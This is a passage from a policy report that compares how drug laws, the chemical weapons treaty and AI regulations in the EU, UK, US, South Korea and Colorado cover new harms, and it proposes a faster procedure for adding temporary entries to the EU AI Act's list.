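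The Home Office concluded in its review that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), Transform, which campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, interprets the same review as an admission of extensive failure, because the trade moved to street dealers and new drugs kept appearing. Burgess (2021), in *An evaluation of the Psychoactive Substances Act*, also argues that the Act failed, and objects in principle to criminalising substances without regard to harm. The evidence gives both sides some support, because the ban worked well against shops, which had premises and a business to lose, but much less well against dealers who were already breaking other laws.

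Interviews and other qualitative research suggest that some vulnerable people switched from new substances to traditional drugs, but the Home Office had no data on how many.

The Home Office suggests two reasons why new substances continued to appear. The older Act has harsher penalties, so manufacturers still gain by making substances that are not on its list, and they design products to evade other countries' laws as well as Britain's. An effect-based law in one country therefore cannot remove the incentive to invent substitutes.

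### Nitrous oxide, poppers and the limits of "psychoactive"

A broad definition can still leave doubt about individual products. A prosecution under the British Act requires a forensic laboratory to match the drug to a reference sample. If the compound is new, the prosecution also needs tests showing that it is psychoactive. Police can seize an unfamiliar powder immediately, but a trial may have to wait for these results.

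Defendants in nitrous oxide (laughing gas) cases raised two kinds of challenge. Some argued that the gas was an exempt medicinal product because doctors use it for pain relief. In *R v Chapman and Others* (2017), the Court of Appeal ruled that courts must decide this case by case, and that canisters neither made nor supplied for medical purposes did not qualify. Others disputed that the gas was psychoactive, but the same court held in *R v Rochester* (2018) that it was.

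These rulings clarified the law for later cases, more than two years after the ban began. The Home Office found that nitrous oxide use seemed unaffected. In November 2023, the government listed the gas under the Misuse of Drugs Act, which made possessing it for recreational use an offence.

"Poppers", inhaled chemicals called alkyl nitrites, raised the opposite problem. Many gay men use them, and members of Parliament objected that the bill would ban a relatively low-risk product. In March 2016, the government's drug advisers concluded that poppers fell outside the definition because they affect the brain only indirectly, by widening blood vessels. Ministers accepted this advice. A shopkeeper could hardly have predicted this technical reading from the law's text.

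The general ban also complicated listing. In December 2016, the advisers recommended temporary control orders for several drugs, including the opioid U-47,700. The minister refused because a temporary order would have taken them out of the Psychoactive Substances Act, removing the offence of possessing them in prison. The government listed them permanently the following June. The Act made temporary orders less attractive, but the Home Office found no evidence that it had slowed permanent listing.

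### Purpose: chemical weapons and the Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to what people intend to do with them. The treaty text published by OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty) counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a use that the treaty allows, and has only kinds and amounts that suit that use. Under this general purpose criterion, a water company may use chlorine as a disinfectant, but the same gas becomes a chemical weapon if someone intends to poison people with it.

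The treaty also contains three lists, called schedules, that determine which chemicals governments must declare and which sites inspectors visit. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules. The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the lists, so a chemical can be a banned weapon for years before anyone has to report making it.

The Novichok nerve agents were not yet on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) on 4 March 2018, when an attacker used one in Salisbury, England, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Using it as a weapon already violated the treaty. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces how the agents were later added to the schedule.

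| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury |
| 12 April 2018 | OPCW reports that its laboratories have confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical |
| 30 June 2018 | A second poisoning, in nearby Amesbury, which proves fatal |
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose an amendment |
| 14 January 2019 | OPCW's Executive Council approves their proposal |
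| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects |
| 27 November 2019 | All member states adopt that proposal and a revised Russian one |
| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect |

The listing took effect 826 days after the attack. Preparing a proposal took 226 days, negotiation took 407, and the wait for entry into force took 193. The council approved the first proposal in 90 days. Without Russia's objection, the entries could have taken effect in about October 2019, eight months earlier.

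OPCW's scientific advisers considered reports about the agents in 2011 but found nothing to verify them, and published accounts disagreed about the chemicals' structures. If the ban had covered only listed chemicals, this uncertainty would have left use of the agents lawful. The general purpose criterion applied without anyone having to resolve the uncertainty first.

Listing still made a practical difference. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains that governments had to start notifying transfers of the newly listed chemicals on 7 June 2020. A country already working with them at an undeclared site, for example to develop protective equipment, had until 2 October to declare the site if it wanted to continue the work in 2021. The site would then be inspected. National laws also needed updating. ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical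 Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* explains that Australia's safeguards office had the country's rules ready on 7 June, after finding no company there with an interest in the chemicals.

On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW (2020) found a nerve agent that shared features with two of the new entries but was not on any schedule. Kelle points out that one of the proposals had covered an estimated 300 billion possible structures, yet even a list that broad did not include this closely related agent.

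Nothing in the record shows that the poisoner chose the agent because it was unlisted, although the case looks like substitution. An assassin has little reason to care about declaration rules, and someone may have made the agent years earlier. The attack was still illegal even though the agent was unlisted, because the general ban applied to it, as it had to the agent used in Salisbury.

Although the ban was broad, it was difficult to enforce against a government. Britain accused Russia within nine days of the Salisbury attack, and Russia denied involvement. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries formally questioned Russia about the Navalny case. Russia sent a long set of documents that, in Kelle's judgement, did not answer their questions. The treaty allows a member to demand a challenge inspection of another country's sites, but no member demanded one.

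How clearly the law applies depends on the chemical. Nerve agents have almost no civilian uses, so a government that makes more than a small amount for research or protection will struggle to justify it. For common industrial chemicals, inspectors must judge intent from quantities, equipment and the owner's explanation. The schedules can also be hard to apply. Kelle notes that a chemist can check whether a molecule fits an entry that describes a family of chemicals, but that officials without training in chemistry would probably find this impractical.

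### Coverage compared with enforcement

The table compares the four approaches. "Immediate" means that the rule covers a new item as soon as it exists or, if the rule depends on purpose, as soon as someone intends a banned use.

| Approach | Coverage | First enforcement | Legal certainty | Observed substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (US analogue law) | Immediate | Arrest can be quick; proof starts again with each drug | Low, since experts may disagree | New stimulants stayed on sale; no reliable measure |
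| Class (fentanyl) | Immediate within the class | Possible once a laboratory identifies the molecule | High for chemists | Nitazenes spread; cause unproven |
| Effect (UK Act) | Immediate | 186 arrests in three months; new compounds need testing | Moderate, with disputes at the edges | Shops to street dealers; some users to older drugs |
| Purpose (chemical weapons) | Immediate | Laboratory confirmation in 39 days; no challenge inspection | High for nerve agents, lower for industrial chemicals | Unlisted relative used 74 days after listing; motive unknown |

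Authorities often listed individual substances even when they already had a general rule, for different reasons. The DEA moved to list AET after a court found the analogue test too vague. Britain listed nitrous oxide to cover possession as well as sale. The OPCW's members listed the Novichok agents so that governments would have to declare them and admit inspectors. Only AET had escaped the general rule, while listing the other two added offences or duties to an existing ban.

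## Lists and principles compared for AI

Legal theory helps explain why authorities add lists to general principles they already have. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. For a rule, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, they decide before people act. For a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court or authority decides afterwards, when it judges what someone did. An Annex III entry works mostly as a rule, and a ban on unfair practices is a standard.

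A rule costs more to create, because someone has to study the conduct and settle the answer in advance. A standard costs more to use, because each company needs advice on what it means and each court has to work out an answer. The total cost therefore depends on how many cases there are:

a rule is cheaper when: number of cases > extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case

Suppose a new Annex III entry (a rule) costs €3 million more to prepare than relying on a general test (a standard), but saves each company €10,000 in legal advice. The entry is cheaper overall if more than 300 companies need to know whether the law covers them. Rules therefore suit frequent, similar conduct such as credit scoring, while standards suit rare or varied conduct, where each entry would settle only a few cases. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply if they can find out cheaply beforehand what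 the law requires.

This simple version leaves out the harm that occurs while officials write the rule. If that harm came to €7 million, and a standard would have prevented all of it, the break-even point would rise to 1,000 companies. A country can also use both, covering a new use with a general test while few companies offer it and adding a list entry once enough of them need a clear answer.

### Uncertainty and uneven enforcement

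One objection to standards is that their uncertainty changes behaviour in both directions. A cautious company may drop a harmless product because its lawyers cannot rule out a fine. A bolder one may carry on if it expects €300,000 in profit and sees a 10 per cent chance of a €1 million fine. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) revisits the comparison using behavioural science, which does not assume that people respond to law perfectly rationally. If sellers tend to interpret vague words in their own favour, a standard will deter them less than its drafters expect.

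Companies also know more than regulators about what safeguards would cost. Under a standard that requires reasonable safeguards, a company can exaggerate those costs, or put off cheaper methods, hoping the regulator will expect less of it. A company has less to gain from doing this under a fixed rule.

Court decisions can reduce the uncertainty. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) discusses precedent as part of how laws evolve, since people can learn from a ruling on one case how the law applies to similar ones. But many AI cases end without a ruling, in a settlement or a closed investigation.

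Standards also depend heavily on who enforces them. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, totalling €47,000. Across Europe, only 1.3 per cent of cases under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. Many of those cases may not have deserved one, but a company deciding whether to take a risk will consider how unlikely a fine is. Lists have the same problem when nobody enforces them. Some nudification sites, for example, were still online on the day of the EU ban.

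### Three clocks

Clarity time is the third part of speed, alongside coverage time and the time until an authority first acts. It runs from a use's first appearance until companies can find out what they have to do. A legal system can be fast on one of these measures and slow on another.

Italy's case against ChatGPT shows all three. OpenAI launched the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and the GDPR already applied to its handling of Italians' data, so coverage time was zero. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, 120 days after the launch, the Garante temporarily banned the processing of Italian users' data. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy, and on 11 April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI would have to make. The Garante announced ChatGPT's return on 28 April, according to a timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian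 court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

Final decisions took far longer. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over its legal basis for using personal data in training, its age checks and other matters. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the original ban, and Ireland's regulator became the company's lead authority in February 2024. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the case at that point, as other national authorities had done.

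Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts this as Europe's only final GDPR fine over generative AI, although that seems to omit the 2025 fine on Replika's developer. Companies that hoped to learn from the case when they may train a model on personal data still have no answer. The emergency order worked because the Garante could act before anyone had settled the hard questions, but the order didn't settle them either.

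In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair business practices under a law that does not mention AI. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC applied this test to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed or accused innocent customers.

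The FTC filed its complaint in December 2023, about 11 years after Rite Aid began using facial recognition and more than three years after it stopped. The settlement barred the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The complaint helped other retailers by describing specific failures, such as not testing the system's accuracy and not training staff. However, a settlement does not bind courts in later cases.

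New leadership can also change how an agency applies a standard, even when the wording of the law stays the same. In 2024, the FTC used the unfairness test against Rytr, an AI writing service that could turn a few words into a detailed product review. Two of the five commissioners dissented. The FTC issued its final order in December 2024 and, under new leadership, set it aside a year later because it concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation.

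Britain relies on existing regulators to oversee AI. In March 2023, its government published five principles for them to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways to contest a decision. The principles have no legal force of their own, and as of December 2026 Britain has no general AI law, so regulators can act only under other laws, such as those on data protection, equality or consumer rights. This approach has no list to update, but it can leave a harmful use without a responsible regulator.

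The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, acted fairly quickly on My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat introduced in Britain in February 2023. That October, the office issued a preliminary notice alleging that Snap, the app's owner, might not have properly assessed the privacy risks, especially to teenagers. It closed the investigation in May 2024 after Snap carried out a fuller assessment. Other companies learned that they needed to assess such risks before a launch, but the case did not settle which features were too risky to offer.

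### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines a system as high-impact if it could seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area, such as healthcare, energy, hiring or loan decisions. A harmful system outside these areas does not qualify, so the requirement of serious effects narrows the list instead of extending it.

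South Korea's government can add areas by decree, which is faster than passing a new law, but it did not use this power. Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, reports that the responsible ministry chose to add none in its first draft. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that the final decree stayed largely as drafted.

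Within months, a gap appeared in the AI Basic Act, which covered AI for hiring but did not clearly cover AI that assigns work to people already hired. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act to job placement, task allocation and personnel management. It was one of nine bills to amend the Act that members of parliament introduced between 22 June and 3 August. In November, a national committee decided that the government should generally amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

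Enforcement of South Korea's AI Basic Act has barely started. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry will generally put off investigations and fines except in cases of serious harm, such as a death or a human rights violation. Min puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $22,500. The ministry has published guidelines and runs a help desk, but a lawyer quoted in 김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, said in November that it was still unclear who had which duties. A list can still be unclear if its entries depend on words such as "serious".

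Colorado adopted a list-based law on high-risk AI in May 2024, postponed it, and replaced it on 14 May 2026 before it had taken effect. The replacement is due to begin on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), more than 31 months after the governor signed the original. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May 2026 that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the replacement (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

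The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. In these areas, it covers any technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about whether someone gets access, or on what terms. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. A tool that predicts which tenants will complain about repairs would therefore fall under the law once a landlord used it to choose tenants, but it seems to fall outside the EU's entry on creditworthiness.

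Colorado can cover this much partly because the duties are light. A company must tell people that it uses such a tool, and after a bad outcome it has 30 days to explain the tool's role. People can then correct factual errors about themselves and ask for a human review, where that is commercially reasonable. Companies must keep relevant records for three years, which could help an investigator work out when a new use began. Companies do not have to pass an assessment before launch, so covering a use by mistake burdens them less than mistakenly adding it to Annex III would.

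Sellers might respond by using the exceptions. Colorado's law excludes tools that an individual uses only to summarise or organise information for human review. A seller could replace a tenant's risk score with a "summary" that puts every past complaint at the top. The attorney general would then have to show that the summary contained an inference that influenced the landlord. California's rules, which take effect on the same day, leave a wider gap. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement, so an employer can avoid them by having a trained person with real authority review each result.

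Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, the day the law takes effect. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies will see the final rules only shortly before that date. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber wants at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the date companies must comply. That delay would give companies more certainty, but a use that doubles every three months could grow 16-fold in 12 months.

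| System and example | Coverage | First action | Clear requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: ChatGPT in Italy | Immediate | 120 days after launch | 132 days for temporary conditions; no ruling on the main questions |
| FTC unfairness test: Rite Aid | Immediate | About 11 years | About 11 years, through a settlement |
| UK data protection: My AI | Immediate | About 7 months | About 15 months, with no binding ruling |
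| South Korea's list | Immediate in listed areas since January 2026; otherwise a decree or new law | Most action deferred for at least a year | Guidelines exist, but disputes continue |
| Colorado's list | Immediate in seven areas from January 2027 | None yet | Rules due by the start date |

The first three rows probably make principles look faster than they are. Those rows include only cases in which an authority acted, and ChatGPT was one of the most famous products in the world. Authorities might take as long to act on an obscure tenant-scoring tool as they did on Rite Aid's cameras, or never notice it.

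### General clauses in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains some general tests. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Neither clause names an industry or product, so both can apply to a use that nobody foresaw.

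Article 5(1)(a) and Article 5(1)(b) also require that the system aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, and that it cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under Article 5(1)(a), it must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Gasiola and colleagues point out that applying Article 5(1)(b) requires someone to assess the actual probability of significant harm. The provider makes that assessment first, and has an obvious interest in the result.

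Articles 79 to 82 give national market surveillance authorities powers over systems that present a risk. Under Article 79, an authority with good reason to suspect a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict the system in its own country. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns an Article 5 ban.

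Article 80 lets an authority check and overrule a provider's claim that its system in an Annex III area is not high-risk. Article 81 lets the Commission settle disagreements over national measures. Article 82 goes furthest, because it lets an authority demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, though it applies only to high-risk systems.

An authority can evaluate an unlisted system under Article 79, but it can order changes only if the system breaks the Act, and most of the Act's duties do not apply to unlisted systems. The table applies the clauses to three hypothetical products.

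| Product | Manipulation ban | Exploitation ban | Articles 79 to 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt collection agent that invents a court date | Probably, if it is likely to cause significant harm | Possibly, if it targets people in financial distress | Authority can order changes if a ban applies |
| Debt collection agent that tells the truth but calls 20 times a day | Doubtful, since it does not deceive | Possibly | Same |
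| Tool that predicts which tenants will complain | No, since it does not change the tenant's behaviour | No, for the same reason | Authority can evaluate it but probably not order changes |

The bans therefore work best for systems that persuade or pressure people, and do little about systems that judge people without their knowledge, which is how many Annex III uses cause harm. Legislators could narrow the gap by removing the words "high-risk" from Article 82. An authority could then deal with any AI system it could show to be dangerous, without waiting for it to be listed. But a company could meet every duty in the Act and still face an order it could not have predicted.

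The EU's General Product Safety Regulation is another fallback. It requires consumer products to be safe even if no specific rule covers them, and the AI Act's introductory text describes it as a safety net for products whose AI is not high-risk. It is of little use against unfair treatment by a landlord or employer, because it concerns the safety of consumer products.

The power to evaluate a system could still produce good evidence. Lewis and colleagues explain that authorities investigating a high-risk system can obtain its technical documentation and even its code. They also ask what role these authorities will have when the harm is to fundamental rights, which product inspectors know less well than physical safety. In Ireland, ten agencies and departments oversee the product laws connected with the Act and nine other bodies protect fundamental rights, so a report about a new use could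 easily reach the wrong one.

### Mixed designs

A law can state a general duty and list examples of breaches, as the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does. Courts may then interpret the general duty as covering only practices that resemble the examples, and companies may treat the list as complete. Drafters can reduce both risks by stating that the examples do not limit the duty.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) combines a named harm with a general test of what a system could foreseeably produce. A seller therefore can't easily avoid the rule by calling a nudification tool a photo editor. The rule exempts edits that neither expose more of a person's intimate parts nor change the nature of any sexual activity shown. Legislators still had to identify the harm first, so this design would not have shortened the delay in coverage in 2019.

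Colorado's AI law covers decisions by group, in seven areas, much as the US fentanyl ban covers molecules by group. Harm can shift outside the listed groups, as may have happened when nitazenes spread. Lawmakers can also narrow the groups for political reasons. Colorado's 2024 law covered decisions about legal services, but its replacement does not.

Temporary list entries, like those in British and US drug law, would suit AI uses whose benefits are unclear. But companies may not invest in expensive safeguards for a rule that might last only 12 months, and some may withdraw the product and wait. Officials may also keep extending the entry to avoid a decision, as Congress did with the fentanyl order. A temporary AI entry should therefore impose duties that companies can meet quickly, such as notifying people and keeping logs, and be extended no more than once.

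Setting fixed deadlines after an alert works only if officials cannot choose when the countdown begins, as the 2-MMC case showed. Deadlines can also encourage hasty work, so officials need the option to ask for more evidence once, for a limited time.

### A procedure for a new use

These designs can be combined. Suppose a company begins selling "complaint scoring", which reads a tenant's emails and repair requests and predicts how much trouble the tenant will cause. Landlords use the score to decide whose lease to renew. A tenants' union sends the authority ten documented cases. The procedure below would add a temporary entry to the EU list 126 days after the union sends them.

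| Step | Days | Ends on day | Borrowed feature | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority records the report and publishes a short notice | 5 | 5 | EU alerts about new drugs | Monitoring can continue for years, so the clock starts with the report |
| Sellers and AI providers supply usage figures | 14 | 19 | FTC orders for information | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Authority opens an assessment, asks once for more evidence, or closes the case with reasons | 21 | 40 | Initial report on a new drug | Officials may close difficult cases, so they must publish their reasons |
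| Standing expert panel assesses the risk | 42 | 82 | The EU drugs agency's Scientific Committee | Experts may disagree about what the use is |
| Commission decides on a temporary entry | 14 | 96 | Two-week limit on a decision in the EU drug procedure | The Commission had no fixed limit for the ban itself and took 140 days over 2-MMC |
| Companies prepare | 30 | 126 | Notice period for a US emergency ban | Strict temporary controls can block useful work, so the duties are light |
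| Entry expires unless the Commission confirms it | 365 | 491 | British temporary drug orders | Repeated extensions, so only one is allowed |

A request for more evidence could add 30 days, so the entry would take effect on day 156. If complaint scoring doubled every three months, it would grow by a factor of about 2.6 in 126 days. In the earlier example of the current procedure, listing took 33 to 36 months.

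The temporary entry would need a testable definition, such as "software that uses a tenant's past communications to predict future complaints, demands or disputes, when a landlord uses the result in a decision about a tenancy". The panel should publish a few borderline cases with it. For example, the entry would not cover a program that sorts repair requests by urgency unless the landlord also used its output to choose which leases to renew. Landlords would have to tell tenants about the score, keep records and offer a human review.

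The workload seems manageable. If the authority received 58 reports a year, the number of flags in the earlier screening example, about six cases would be in the first 40 days of the process at any time. If it sent 12 of them to the panel, the panel would usually be working on one or two. Companies might send false reports to damage a rival, so the authority should require documented cases or confirmation from an independent source before starting the clock.

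The Commission could not use this procedure today, because Article 7 does not allow temporary entries or let it bypass the objection period. Some other EU laws include an urgent procedure, under which a delegated act applies immediately and lapses if the European Parliament or the Council objects. Legislators could add one to the AI Act. They would also need to decide who pays for the panel and what happens if the Commission misses its deadline. They could make a temporary entry take effect automatically in that case if the panel has recommended it, though this would give unelected experts considerable power.

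### Where the comparison with drugs and chemicals breaks down

A chemist can identify a drug from a sample, but an investigator can't tell from a copy of an AI model how it is being used. The same model can write a landlord's advertisements, answer tenants' questions and score their complaints. To prove that the landlord used it to score complaints, an investigator needs the instructions that the landlord's software gave the model, the scores the model returned, and records of which leases the landlord then refused to renew. Much of this evidence belongs to the landlord.

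Substitution is also easier with AI than with drugs. A drug maker who wants to avoid a ban on a named molecule has to find another one, produce it and hope that buyers like the effect. The seller of complaint scoring could rename it "maintenance planning" without changing the code. Definitions of AI uses therefore have to depend on what people do with the output, and authorities have to check that in practice. The ban on chemical weapons is a closer model than drug lists because it also depends on purpose, but its inspectors can compare quantities of a chemical with a factory's stated needs. A similar comparison would reveal little about complaint scoring, because a landlord with 200 flats needs about the same software to plan repairs as to pick out tenants who complain.

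AI systems can also change after an authority has tested them. The provider of an online service can update its model overnight, whereas a seized powder will give much the same test result a year later. Authorities would have to record which version they tested and repeat the test after important updates.

Some of these differences make AI easier to control. The provider of an online AI service can block a use for all customers within hours, whereas nobody can recall a drug that people have already bought. The provider may also have records showing how many customers were affected. Neither advantage applies to a model that people download and run on their own computers.

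A drug ban is usually meant to remove the substance from general sale, whereas a control on an AI use has to leave the same system available for everything else. A badly drafted list entry is therefore worse the more harmless uses it covers. If the definition of complaint scoring covered any software that reads tenants' messages, it would also burden translation tools that help tenants report a broken boiler.
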